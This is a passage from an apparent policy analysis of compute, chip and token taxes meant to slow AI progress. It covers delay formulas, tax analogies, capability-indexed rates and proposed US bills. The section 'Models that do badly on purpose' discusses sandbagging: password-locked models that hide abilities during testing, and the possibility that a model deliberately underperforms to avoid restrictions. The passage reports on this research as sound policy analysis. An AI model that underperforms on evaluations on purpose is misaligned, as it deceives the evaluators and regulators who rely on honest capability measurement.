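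| Year | Tax | Tax per 10^24 operations | Tax as a share of the pre-tax price | Cost of the original capability, with tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any of the three | $175,000 | 25% | $87.5 million |
| 2 | $7,500 per chip | $62,000 | 17% | $4.7 million |
| 2 | 25% of the price | $89,000 | 25% | $5.0 million |
| 2 | $7.50 per trillion FLOP/s | $175,000 | 49% | $5.9 million |
| 4 | $7,500 per chip | $22,000 | 12% | $252,000 |
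| 4 | 25% of the price | $46,000 | 25% | $281,000 |
| 4 | $7.50 per trillion FLOP/s | $175,000 | 96% | $441,000 |

The per-chip tax weakens fastest. After four years, a buyer pays an eighth as much tax per operation, because one new chip does the work of eight older ones. The tax also encourages chipmakers to put more performance into each chip, which would weaken it even faster.

The percentage tax stays at 25 percent of the chip's price, while the performance tax nearly quadruples as a share of the price in four years. In a shortage, that share would shrink instead, because chip prices would rise while the tax per unit of performance stayed the same.

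None of the three taxes makes up for better algorithms. Without any tax, the capability would cost $225,000 in year 4. The performance tax nearly doubles that cost, but the total is still about 200 times lower than in year 0.

A percentage tax is also the easiest to reduce without changing the chip, because customs officials usually value an import at the price the importer paid. Suppose a factory in Taiwan charges $8,000 to make a chip that Nvidia sells for $30,000. Under a 25 percent tariff, a company that buys from Nvidia pays $7,500 in tax. A company like Google, which designs its own AI chips, might pay only $2,000 on an equally fast chip because it buys directly from the factory. A percentage tariff could therefore push large developers to design their own chips, which small companies can't afford to do. A performance tax would be the same for both chips, but officials would have to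 agree on how to measure performance, which has been a problem for export controls for thirty years.

All three taxes apply when a company buys a chip, not when it uses one, so running chips for six years instead of four would cut the tax per operation by a third. The company would also be using older, slower hardware, so a tax on new chips might slow it down in a way the table doesn't show.

### The gasoline tax

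The federal gasoline tax is a fixed tax on an input that Americans have learned to use more efficiently. It has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993. New cars and light trucks averaged about 21 miles per gallon that year and about 27 three decades later, so the tax on each mile fell from 0.88 to 0.68 cents. Consumer prices also more than doubled, so after inflation the tax per mile is about 65 percent lower than in 1993. Drivers of electric cars don't pay it.

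The amount of tax paid per operation under the table's $7,500 chip tax falls by the same 65 percent in two years, and the amount per unit of capability falls by 96 percent because algorithms also improve.

The gasoline tax pays for roads, and since 2008 Congress has repeatedly had to top up the road fund with other money, so it has had plenty of warning that the tax falls short. Faivre and Cen think taxes have an advantage over other AI rules because Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while other bills often need more votes in the Senate. The gasoline tax suggests that an easier procedure isn't enough to get a tax raised, because legislators still have to answer to the people who pay it. Meanwhile, inflation and efficiency lower the tax without a vote.

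### How much delay a tax buys

Suppose a company spends the same number of dollars on compute every year, and each dollar buys G times as much effective compute as the year before. A tax at rate t on the full cost of compute divides what the company can buy by 1 + t. The company reaches the level it would have had without the tax once progress has multiplied its effective compute by that same factor. If this takes d years, then

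G^d = 1 + t

d = ln(1 + t) ÷ ln G

If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the combined annual improvement, G, is 1.4 × 3 = 4.2. A 100 percent tax then delays the company by ln 2 ÷ ln 4.2 = 0.48 years, or about six months, and a 25 percent tax delays it by about two months. A one-year delay requires a tax of G − 1, or 320 percent.

| Yearly growth in effective compute per dollar (G) | Delay from a 25% tax | Delay from a 100% tax | Tax needed for a one-year delay |
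|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4: better hardware only | 8 months | 25 months | 40% |
| 4.2: algorithms improve 3-fold | 1.9 months | 5.8 months | 320% |
| 14: algorithms improve 10-fold | 1.0 month | 3.2 months | 1,300% |
| 84: algorithms improve 60-fold | 0.6 months | 1.9 months | 8,300% |

A common objection in online debates about AI timelines is that effective compute more than doubles every year, so even a worldwide 100 percent surtax on AI chips would cause a delay of only months. The formula supports this. If effective compute per dollar doubled once a year, a 100 percent tax would delay a company by exactly one year, and faster growth would shorten the delay.

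The delay is just as short for a small group that wants to catch up with an old capability. If a group has $1 million and the capability costs $70 million today, then at G = 4.2 the group can afford it in 3.0 years without a tax, 3.1 years with a 25 percent tax and 3.4 years with a 100 percent tax.

Supporters of a tax have two good answers. One is that a delay of several months may be worth having. If a dangerous capability arrives half a year later, regulators and companies have more time to prepare, and the tax revenue can fund some of the preparation. Whether this justifies doubling the price of computation depends on how well people use the time.

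A chip tax causes little delay by itself, but it would cause much more if the government could also slow algorithmic progress by restricting research. If a research ban stopped algorithmic progress completely, G would fall from 4.2 to 1.4, and the delay from a 25 percent tax would rise from two months to eight, because each month of progress would offset less of the tax.

Much harsher measures would cause longer delays. If governments limited chip production so severely that the leading developers had 99 percent less effective compute than otherwise, the delay at G = 4.2 would be ln 100 ÷ ln 4.2, or 3.2 years. A tax of 9,900 percent would cause the same loss for a company with a fixed budget, and would effectively ban chip purchases for almost everyone.

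Governments are also a long way from taxing chips at even 25 percent overall. Ramzanali points out that American tax law subsidises AI, for example by exempting data centres from state sales taxes and letting companies deduct equipment costs early. If a state ended an exemption from a 6 percent sales tax, the delay at G = 4.2 would be about two weeks.

### Why the delay doesn't grow

On a logarithmic chart, steady growth in effective compute is a straight line, and G determines its slope. A percentage tax shifts the line down once without changing its slope. With a 25 percent tax, effective compute runs about two months behind the untaxed line, and the delay is the same ten years later. To slow progress continually, a policy has to reduce the slope.

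A fixed tax per chip does worse than this because the gap between the two lines narrows over time. Under the assumptions in the table of three taxes, its delay shrinks from two months at the start to one month after four years.

The performance tax is the exception because it sets a minimum price for an operation. A buyer has to pay the tax however cheap the hardware becomes. The delay it causes grows from two months to almost six months after four years and about 18 months after ten years. By then the tax is more than seven times the pre-tax price, so cheaper hardware barely lowers the total price. Effective compute per dollar grows only a little faster than algorithms improve, approaching threefold a year instead of 4.2-fold.

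The performance tax does slow growth, but only by cancelling hardware progress. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, growth falls from 14-fold towards tenfold a year, and the delay after ten years is less than ten months. To cancel algorithmic progress too, the tax rate would have to rise as models need fewer operations.

### Budgets that respond to the tax

A company may not keep its budget fixed. It could spend more to make up for the tax, or decide that the next model is no longer worth the money. Economists describe this with the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is e, a company that faces a price 1 + t times as high buys (1 + t)^e times fewer operations, and

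d = e × ln(1 + t) ÷ ln G

The fixed budget is the case where e is 1. The table covers the 100 percent tax at G = 4.2 for other values of e.

| Elasticity | What the company does with its budget | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doubles it | None |
| 0.5 | Raises it by 41% | 2.9 months |
| 1 | Keeps it the same | 5.8 months |
| 2 | Cuts it in half | 11.6 months |

Nobody knows the right elasticity for frontier training. A company that is afraid of losing a race will probably pay more rather than train a smaller model, at least while investors keep funding it. A company that must recover each model's cost from customers will be more sensitive to price. Buyers of the imports from Mexico kept spending more as units became more expensive, but this doesn't show that they don't care about price, because the machines were getting much faster and the price per operation was falling.

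The leaders' budgets have also been growing, which shortens the delay even if the tax doesn't affect the budgets. If spending triples each year and G is 4.2, a leader's effective compute grows 12.6-fold a year. A 100 percent tax then sets the leader back 3.3 months instead of 5.8, and a 25 percent tax about one month.

A tariff on chips and servers raises only part of the cost of compute. CCIA estimates that a 25 percent tariff on both adds 15.6 percent to the cost of a data centre. On that estimate, the delay for a fixed budget at G = 4.2 falls from 1.9 months to 1.2. Counting electricity and staff would shorten it further.

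Companies could also avoid a national tax by training in countries where the tax is lower. Faivre and Cen list this among the main weaknesses of AI taxes. A tax on chips is easier to enforce at a border than a tax on computation, but chips installed in a foreign data centre never cross that border. If the tax covered only GPUs, designers could also avoid it by selling other kinds of AI chips for the same work. The customs definition prevents this by covering any logic chip with the specified performance.

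### When chips are scarce

The delay formula assumes that buyers pay the whole tax, which they might not do in a shortage. CCIA reports that suppliers of critical data-centre components can't keep up with demand. In such a market, the price of a chip depends more on what buyers are willing to pay than on what it costs to make.

Suppose chip factories around the world are already running at full capacity, and buyers will take every chip at $30,000. If all governments impose a 25 percent tax at once, buyers still won't take that many chips for more than $30,000 each, including tax. The seller has to cut its own price to $24,000, and the tax adds $6,000. Buyers get the same chips for the same money, so governments collect part of the seller's profit without slowing AI.

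This would probably change after a few years. With less profit on each chip, chipmakers would have less reason to build new factories, so there would eventually be fewer chips than without the tax. The size of the reduction depends on how large their profits are. If a chip costs $8,000 to make and sells for $24,000, chipmakers still have a strong reason to build.

If only the United States taxes chips, the seller can still get $30,000 elsewhere, so it has no reason to accept $24,000 from an American buyer. Americans would pay close to the full tax and buy fewer chips, and companies in other countries would buy the rest. The tax would slow American developers by up to the amount in the formula while speeding up their foreign competitors. If chip supply is fixed, total training worldwide would stay about the same.

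A worldwide tax would have its smallest immediate effect during a chip shortage, and a national tax would mostly move chips between countries. High revenue in these conditions wouldn't show that the tax was slowing AI, which fits the Tax Policy Center's view that raising revenue and slowing AI are conflicting goals. The Tax Policy Center also warns that revenue from a compute tax will shrink as training becomes more efficient. That would happen if developers used better methods to train the same models with fewer chips, but so far they have used them to train larger models, and spending on chips has risen.

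### Less compute for research

Companies use the same chips for experiments as for training. If a tax leaves them with less compute for testing new ideas, algorithms may improve more slowly, which would make the delay longer than the formula suggests.

How much longer the delay becomes depends on why research needs compute. One possibility is that each discovery becomes feasible once a company can afford experiments of a certain size. For the leader whose spending triples each year, operations grow 4.2-fold a year and double every 5.8 months. A 100 percent tax halves its operations, so it delays every discovery by 5.8 months. The company then has fewer operations and is also using older methods. Its total delay rises from 3.3 months to 5.8 but stays there, because the tax again leaves its rate of progress unchanged.

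The tax would do more if less compute meant permanently slower progress. If halving the experiments cut the growth in algorithmic efficiency from 3-fold to 2.5-fold a year, G would fall from 4.2 to 3.5 for a company with a fixed budget. The delay would start at six months and grow to 13 months after five years and 21 months after ten. This is the best case for a chip tax, but the 2.5-fold figure is only an assumption. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some improvements appear only in large training runs makes it more plausible that compute limits research, but Patel and Han measured six years of progress with very small runs, which makes it less plausible.

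The tax also gives companies a reason to look for more efficient training methods, as Faivre and Cen expect. This is welcome if the tax is meant to save power or water, but it undermines a tax meant to hold back capabilities. If the extra effort raised the growth in algorithmic efficiency only slightly, from 3-fold to 3.3-fold a year, the gain would cancel a 25 percent tax in a little over two years and a 100 percent tax in about seven. After that, the company would have more effective compute than it would have had without the tax.

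## Tying a tax rate to capability

Under a fixed tax on chips, developers get more capability from each taxed operation every year. A government could make up for this by raising the rate in line with an index of algorithmic efficiency, or by testing finished models and charging more for the capable ones. It could also set a target for some outcome, such as unemployment or the abilities of the best public model, and raise the rate whenever the outcome misses the target.

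A chipmaker sells a chip before anyone knows whether it will be used to train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. A tax at the point of sale therefore can't depend on the resulting model's capability, and a rate based on tests can be set only once there is a model to test. A point-of-sale tax can be tied to an efficiency index or a missed target, because both give one rate for every buyer.

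### A rate that rises with algorithmic efficiency

If the tax is τ dollars per operation, and algorithmic efficiency has grown by a factor A since the base year, then

tax per unit of effective compute = τ ÷ A

To keep this constant, τ has to grow as fast as A. If efficiency triples each year, a rate of $1 has to become $3 after one year, $9 after two and $81 after four.

The table applies this to the performance tax from the previous section, with the same assumptions about chip prices, chip speeds and the capability that takes 10^26 operations in year 0.

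| Year | Tax per trillion FLOP/s | Tax on the latest chip | Tax as a share of the pre-tax price | Cost of the original capability, with tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7.50 | $7,500 | 25% | $87.5 million |
| 2 | $67.50 | $191,000 | 441% | $21.5 million |
| 4 | $607.50 | $4.8 million | 7,780% | $17.7 million |

An indexed performance tax sets a minimum price for a capability. Anyone who trains a model as good as the original pays $17.5 million in tax, however much algorithms improve. With a fixed rate, the total cost of training such a model would fall to $441,000 by year 4.

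The tax would almost permanently stop the progress of a company with a fixed budget, because its effective compute could never exceed five times what it could buy in year 0. By the same reasoning as the delay formula, after four years the company would be three years behind where it would have been without the tax, and it would fall almost another full year behind each year after that. A leading company that triples its spending every year would still advance, but its effective compute would grow about threefold a year instead of 12.6-fold.

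The tax rate would have to rise about 400-fold in four years to keep the cost of reaching the capability at its original $87.5 million, because the tax would also have to make up for the fall in the cost of training itself.

### Everyone else who buys chips

Most chip users don't train frontier models, and many use methods that improve slowly. Suppose a weather service uses $100,000 of chip time a year for forecasts that always take the same number of operations. In year 0 it pays $25,000 in tax. By year 4 the chip time costs only $26,000, but the tax is about $2 million. If forecasting algorithms improved half as fast as hardware, a rate that Katja Grace's 2013 survey found to be roughly typical of older fields, the tax would still be about $1 million.

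Companies that run AI models would do better, provided they kept up with new methods, because the number of operations needed to answer a question at a given quality has also fallen about threefold a year. The tax on such an answer would therefore stay roughly constant. A hospital that kept using the same model in the same way would pay 81 times as much tax after four years. Gamers would fare worst. A graphics card like the RTX 4090 performs about 330 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, so the tax on it in year 4 would be about $200,000.

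The government could exempt such buyers, as the American tariff exempts consumer electronics and research. But a buyer could promise an exempt use at the time of sale and use the chip for something else two years later. Refunding the tax once buyers prove how they used the chip would be safer, but the weather service would first have to pay $4.8 million in tax on a $62,000 chip and then wait to get it back.

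An annual increase would also cause a rush every December, since a chip bought on 1 January would carry three times as much tax as one bought the day before. Monthly increases of 9.6 percent would spread the rush over the year, but buyers would still have a reason to stockpile. Companies with a lot of cash could buy years of supply early, while small companies and universities couldn't.

These problems are much smaller if the tax applies when a company uses chips for a large training run and cloud providers report the operations used. The weather service would then pay nothing, and hoarding chips wouldn't lower the tax. But this tax is harder to collect than one at customs, and the government would have to decide what counts as training.

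### Errors in the index

The rate also depends on the yearly gain, and researchers' estimates of it differ by orders of magnitude. If the gain is 1.6-fold, as Gundlach estimates, a $1 rate should rise to $6.55 after four years. It should rise to $10,000 if the gain is tenfold, as Ho guesses, and to about $13 million if it is 60-fold, Scher's headline figure.

An error in the assumed rate of progress compounds every year. If the law assumes threefold annual progress but actual progress is tenfold, the tax per unit of effective compute falls by 99 percent in four years. If the two rates are reversed, it rises 123-fold over the same period, which is more than most buyers could afford.

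Instead of relying on a fixed assumption, a government could measure efficiency each year, for example by finding the least training compute anyone has used to reach a certain benchmark score. But the result depends heavily on which score it picks, as Scher's data showed. The companies with the best methods also have the best data, and they keep most of it secret.

Such an index would give companies another reason to keep their training methods secret. A company that publishes a better method raises the measured efficiency and therefore everyone's tax rate, including its own. If it keeps the method secret, it pays the old rate on fewer operations. Indexing wouldn't reduce the reward for finding better methods, since a company's private discovery lowers its own tax without changing the index.

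### Charging more for more capable models

A tax on deployment can distinguish between models, unlike a tax on chips. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes a "capability-gated" tax on AI use, with a rate that rises with the system's capability. The tax is meant to slow job losses. On this view, weaker systems mostly help people with their work, while stronger ones are more likely to replace them, so a flat tax would discourage a lot of harmless use.

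The case for the proposal depends on evidence about how AI affects jobs. If job losses track how much AI is used rather than how capable it is, a flat rate would fit better, and if AI doesn't replace workers even at high capability, there would be no reason for the tax. felipecalerof also names two serious problems. Officials would have trouble ranking systems by capability, since simple measures, such as operations per question, are poor guides to it. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also limit how high the rate can go.

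Suppose a company pays $10 to have a hosted model do a job, and could do it equally well for $13 with an open-weight model on its own machines. Once the tax exceeds 30 percent, the company switches and pays no tax. As open-weight models get better and cheaper to run, companies will switch at lower tax rates. The tax would then bring in less money and prevent fewer job losses, even if officials could measure capability perfectly.

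As felipecalerof acknowledges, a deployment tax does little about catastrophic risks, because these come mainly from how capable a model is, not how widely people use it. A company could train a dangerous model and owe no tax until it had customers.

### A progressive tax on research compute

For those risks, felipecalerof would limit the compute that each company spends on research and development. The final training run uses about a tenth of that compute, according to an estimate for one company in one year. The rest goes into experiments, failed runs and synthetic data, which produce most algorithmic progress. Each company would face a yearly cap on research operations, a progressive tax as it approached that cap, and a separate cap on the size of each training run.

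The marginal rate might be zero on the first 10^27 operations a year, 50 percent on the next 4 × 10^27 and 200 percent above that. A company using 6 × 10^27 operations would pay as much tax as 4 × 10^27 operations cost:

4 × 10^27 × 50% + 1 × 10^27 × 200% = 4 × 10^27

At $70 million per 10^26 operations, it would spend $4.2 billion on compute and $2.8 billion on tax. A university using 10^25 operations would owe no tax. These rates are illustrative, and the proposal doesn't depend on them.

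The proposal combines a tax with a cap to address two kinds of harm. If harm grows smoothly with compute, a tax lets the most valuable research continue and makes the rest too expensive. If catastrophe becomes likely beyond some point, a cap is safer, because nobody knows what tax rate would keep every company below that point. felipecalerof expects companies to become willing to pay more as research becomes more productive, so the tax would gradually slow them less. The proposal treats this partly as an advantage, because it relieves some of the pressure that builds up under a fixed cap.

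This is the only tax here aimed directly at algorithmic progress, which a chip tax doesn't affect. How well it would work depends on how much useful research needs large experiments. Reasoning models strengthen the case for the tax, because experiments on models the size of GPT-2 would never have revealed that long chains of reasoning work, though Patel and Han's small experiments weaken it. A company cap would also restrain only the leaders, while others caught up using published methods.

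Companies could relabel experiments as customer use or split themselves into several firms. A tax authority could make a rough check by subtracting customer use from the total capacity of a company's chips, though this fails if the company lies about customer use. The cap on single training runs exists partly because a giant run is harder to disguise.

Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) had suggested something similar when GPT-4 was new. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, he favoured a tax on training runs that rises more than proportionally with their size. If the tax were proportional to the square of the number of operations, a run of 10^26 operations would be taxed 100 times as much as a run of 10^25, so smaller models would be much cheaper to develop.

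But a steeper tax also weakens faster as algorithms improve. When efficiency triples, a given capability takes a third of the operations, so the tax on it falls to a ninth, compared with a third under a proportional tax. The steeper schedule suits the frontier-relative aim because it penalises each year's largest runs, but it does little to keep an old capability expensive.

### Operations, calls and tokens

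A deployment tax also needs a unit to tax. *Position* prefers tokens to operations because halving the operations per answer would halve the tax on each answer if operations were taxed, but not if tokens were.

The token tax in *Position* is a percentage of the customer's bill. At 10 percent, the tax on $1 of tokens is 10 cents. If the price of the same work fell tenfold in a year, the fast end of what *The Price of Progress* found, the tax would fall to 1 cent. A fixed tax per operation that also started at 10 cents would fall to about 3 cents if the work needed a third as many operations. The percentage tax falls faster because cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins also lower the price.

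The shrinking tax on each task doesn't matter much if the goal is revenue, as it mainly is in *Position*. If people spend more on AI every year, a 10 percent tax raises more money every year. But the tax is a poor way to keep automation expensive, because it adds less and less to the price of each task.

A fixed tax per token doesn't vary with price, but it does vary with how many tokens a model uses for an answer. Suppose the tax is 1 cent per thousand tokens. A 500-token answer would be taxed half a cent, while an answer of the same length preceded by 19,500 tokens of reasoning would be taxed 20 cents. The tax would push developers towards models that reason less, or towards longer tokens, so that the same text used fewer of them. *Position* would set separate rates for different model families and languages. When auditors couldn't verify a company's count, they would charge for the average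 number of tokens that its type of model uses. Hidden reasoning makes the count hard to verify because outside auditors can't see those tokens.

A fixed charge per request would be worse. Mowshowitz, responding to such a proposal, objected that it would favour the most powerful models. If the charge is 1 cent, a request to a small model that costs a tenth of a cent becomes 11 times as expensive, while a 10-cent request to a frontier model becomes only 10 percent more expensive. Developers would pack as much work as possible into each request and use the strongest model they could get.

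### A token tax that follows unemployment

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044, U.S. Congress, 2026), now before Congress, ties its tax rate to an outcome. Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill on 6 August with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. It would tax large AI companies and spend the money on public jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and child care.

A company would pay a percentage of the value of its tokens or a percentage of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, whichever is higher. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the rates start at 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for revenue while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and rise when unemployment does. A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe at least $300 million. It would owe more under the token calculation only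 if its tokens were worth more than $15 billion, which might happen if it used many of them itself.

Casar wants both calculations so that companies can't avoid the tax by redefining a token, he says in a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. The bill already offers some protection because it taxes the market value of tokens, not their number, according to PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. If a company made its tokens twice as long and charged twice as much for each, the tax wouldn't change.

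The bill also covers open-weight models. A company that uses one to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The company could still argue that it installed the model for another reason, and tax inspectors would have to find out which jobs it would otherwise have filled.

The bill uses the U-4 unemployment rate, which includes people who have given up looking because they think there is no work for them. It is a good legal measure because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it every month, and no AI company can change it by training a model to do badly on a test. If AI doesn't eliminate many jobs, the rate stays low.

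But unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. In April 2020 the pandemic pushed the standard US unemployment rate to almost 15 percent, and a tax like this would have risen too. PRIA notes that the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, but an ordinary recession might not qualify. The unemployment rate can also miss harm that AI does cause, such as lower wages or people leaving the labour force entirely.

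In an op-ed in The American Prospect, Casar hopes that an AI tax would slow job losses as well as pay for new jobs. A tax of 2 or 3 percent would slow them very little. Even if a 2 percent tax fell entirely on training compute, the delay formula gives a delay of about five days. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, whom Leddy cites in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, doubt that an AI-specific tax would do what its supporters hope, and would rather reform capital taxation in general.

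Unemployment doesn't indicate whether AI models have dangerous capabilities. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might be developed while unemployment is 4 percent, when the tax would still be at its lowest rate.

### The Swiss carbon levy

Switzerland has for years tied the rate of one of its taxes to an outcome. Its levy on heating oil, gas and other heating fuels began in 2008 at 12 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide. The government set a schedule for later increases, reproduced in droit-bilingue.ch's *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012). If emissions in a test year exceeded a certain share of the 1990 level, the levy rose about a year after the test year ended.

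| Year of possible increase | Test year | Increase if emissions were above this share of 1990 | Actual emissions | New levy per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2012 | 79%: 60 francs | Above 79% | 60 francs |
| 2016 | 2014 | 76%: 72 francs; 78%: 84 francs | 78.6% | 84 francs |
| 2018 | 2016 | 73%: 96 francs; 76%: 120 francs | About 75% | 96 francs |
| 2022 | 2020 | 67%: 120 francs | 69% | 120 francs |

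The conditions became stricter over time, so Swiss emissions had to keep falling to avoid an increase in the levy. In 2016, emissions missed the target by enough to trigger only the smaller of two possible increases, and the levy rose automatically from 84 to 96 francs (Le News, *Tax to rise as Switzerland misses emissions target*, 2017).

The levy last rose in January 2022, by a quarter, even though Swiss voters had rejected a new climate law the previous June. According to Enerdata, the existing rules already required the increase. The American gasoline tax has no rule requiring increases, and Congress hasn't raised it since 1993. The Swiss government also returns two thirds of the levy's revenue to households and businesses, which may make the increases easier to accept.

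A chip tax could use the same method, with a rate that rises in steps depending on the capability of the best public model. For instance, if that model exceeded a set level by the end of 2027, the rate might rise from 25 to 50 percent. Companies would know the possible rates years ahead, and legislators wouldn't have to vote for each increase.

The Swiss timetable would be far too slow for AI, however. The levy rose tenfold in 14 years, or about 18 percent a year, while an efficiency-indexed tax would have to rise 200 percent a year if algorithms improve threefold annually. Each increase takes effect two years after the start of the test year that triggers it, and at that rate of improvement the compute needed for a given capability falls ninefold in the meantime. The ordinance's schedule also ends at 120 francs, where the levy has stayed since 2022, according to the Swiss Federal Office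 for the Environment.

### Carbon taxes that adjust themselves

Economists have designed more flexible versions. Gilbert Metcalf's REACT proposal starts with a carbon tax that rises at a standard rate, such as 4 percent a year above inflation. The law also sets limits on total emissions since the tax began. If the total exceeds them, the tax rises faster, at perhaps 10 percent a year, until the total is back within the limits. Because the limits apply to the running total, one cold winter affects the rate less than it would in the Swiss scheme.

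Joseph Aldy would leave more to judgement. Every few years the president would recommend a new rate based on expert reports, and Congress would have to approve or reject it without changing it. This is useful if the original formula might turn out to be wrong, but a hostile Congress could reject every increase.

Neither design can simply use carbon-tax numbers. At REACT's faster rate of 10 percent a year, a tax takes more than 11 years to triple, which would make up for one year of algorithmic progress. A tonne of carbon also does the same damage whoever emits it, this year or next, whereas the same computing operation can contribute much more to a dangerous model after a new discovery.

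### Finding a measure of capability

To tax models by capability, or to raise a chip tax when models improve too quickly, a government needs a measure of capability, such as the score on one hard benchmark. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) shows how quickly models can approach the maximum score on such a benchmark. The best score on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 percent in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version. A tax tied to this score would have risen sharply over that period and then had little room to rise further, because the score could increase by only another 2.4 percentage points.

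Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale. Its statistical model assigns each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, with

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when its capability matches the benchmark's difficulty. Since easy and hard benchmarks share the scale, the index can compare models that have taken different tests.

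The index lasts longer than any single benchmark, but it still needs new benchmarks. As a × (C − D) goes from 0 to 2, the expected score rises from 50 to 88 percent. From 4 to 6, it rises only from 98.2 to 99.8 percent, a gain of less than one question on a 50-question test. If every benchmark becomes that easy, the index can't distinguish the best models. Adding harder benchmarks solves this but requires refitting the index, which can change the scores of models whose developers have already paid the tax.

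METR's time horizon is the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. It has no maximum in principle, but measuring long time horizons requires writing long tasks and paying experts to do them, and a task that takes an expert a month costs a month's salary. METR had few long tasks when it measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 98 hours. If a tax were proportional to the time horizon, it would be about 16 times as high at the top of that interval as at the bottom.

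felipecalerof suggests the growth rate of Epoch's index as one of several warning signs that AI is speeding up its own development, alongside researchers' productivity and the share of compute that a company uses for internal research. A growth rate is even noisier than a score, because it is the difference between two estimates. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference has an error of 2.8. An apparent gain of 4 points in a quarter could then easily be 1 or 7. As one sign among several, this may be good enough, but a tax authority would need something firmer.

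All these tests measure general ability or software skills. None would detect a narrow biology model like AlphaFold, which can't answer most of their questions. A tax aimed at particular dangers would need tests for those dangers, and publishing the tests in enough detail for taxpayers to check the results could help someone build a weapon.

### Models that do badly on purpose

If a high score raises the tax, a developer has a reason to lower the score, and it can do this without making the product worse. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter et al., 2024) describes models trained to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password. A company could do the same with a model it submits for testing, then unlock the abilities for its customers.

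Testers who can train the model themselves have a good chance of catching this. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found that training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden ability. But they had created the locked models for the experiment, and a developer trying to avoid hundreds of millions of dollars in tax might hide the ability more thoroughly. A capable model might also deliberately score low without its developer telling it to, if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions.

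A tax authority could also compare the scores a company submits for tax with the high scores it advertises to attract customers. But companies don't advertise how well their models help with biological weapons, so this check is weakest for the abilities that matter most for safety.

A chip tax is less exposed to this problem because its rate depends only on the best model anywhere. A developer that hid its model's abilities would lower the rate only if it had the best model, and its competitors would save money too. Still, leading developers could keep their strongest models unreleased and out of the index, which they already have other reasons to do.

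### Knowing the rate in advance

Businesses need to know what tax they owe when they set their prices. Suppose the rate is 5 percent of sales for models that score below 150 on an index, and 20 percent for those above. If a model's true score is 149 and the test has a standard error of 2 points, the model has a 31 percent chance of being placed in the higher bracket. On $1 billion in sales, that would add $150 million in tax, enough to justify the expense of challenging the score in court.

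A gradual schedule makes errors in the index less expensive. If the rate rises by one percentage point for every point on the index, an error of 2 points costs the same company $20 million. The government could also set each year's rate from the previous year's results and announce it in advance, but the rate would then lag further behind capability.

The maker of the index is another source of uncertainty. Epoch AI and METR are private organisations that change their methods when they find better ones, as researchers should. If a law named their measures, they could change people's taxes by adding a benchmark. It would be safer for a public agency to adopt a fixed version of the index each year and take responsibility for the result.

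American law already lets an agency recalculate a rate regularly. Every quarter, the Federal Communications Commission resets the rate that phone companies pay into the Universal Service Fund to cover the fund's expected costs. The rate rose from about 6 percent in 2000 to more than 36 percent in 2025, largely because the revenue it applied to shrank. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement, in which a private company prepares the figures but the commission makes the decision. Congress could probably let an agency set a capability-linked rate similarly if it gave clear enough instructions, although the amount needed to fund phone service is easier to calculate than the rate needed to slow AI.

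### Limiting the pace of progress directly

The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, without a tax (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of AI safety legislation on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later.

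Such a limit would set the pace directly, so the government wouldn't have to guess at a tax rate by estimating what companies would pay to exceed that pace. But like the tax, it would need a measure of capability. If the benchmarks saturated, measured growth would stop and no developer would reach the limit, however fast its models improved. A developer near the limit would also have a reason to hide its model's abilities.

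The draft has an advantage over a tax here because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could examine models before release and train the models to reveal hidden abilities, and they might notice progress that a company kept out of public benchmarks. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to about a fifth in that time.

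A capability limit that stays fixed for several years would also become harder to enforce. felipecalerof uses the term "overhang" for the gap between what companies could build and what they are allowed to build. If the limit kept models at one level for two years while algorithms improved threefold each year and hardware 1.4-fold, the cost of reaching the next forbidden level would fall almost 18-fold. More companies and governments could then afford to break the limit, and each would gain more by doing so. Letting capabilities rise slowly would reduce this pressure, but the government would have to decide each year how much of an increase is safe.
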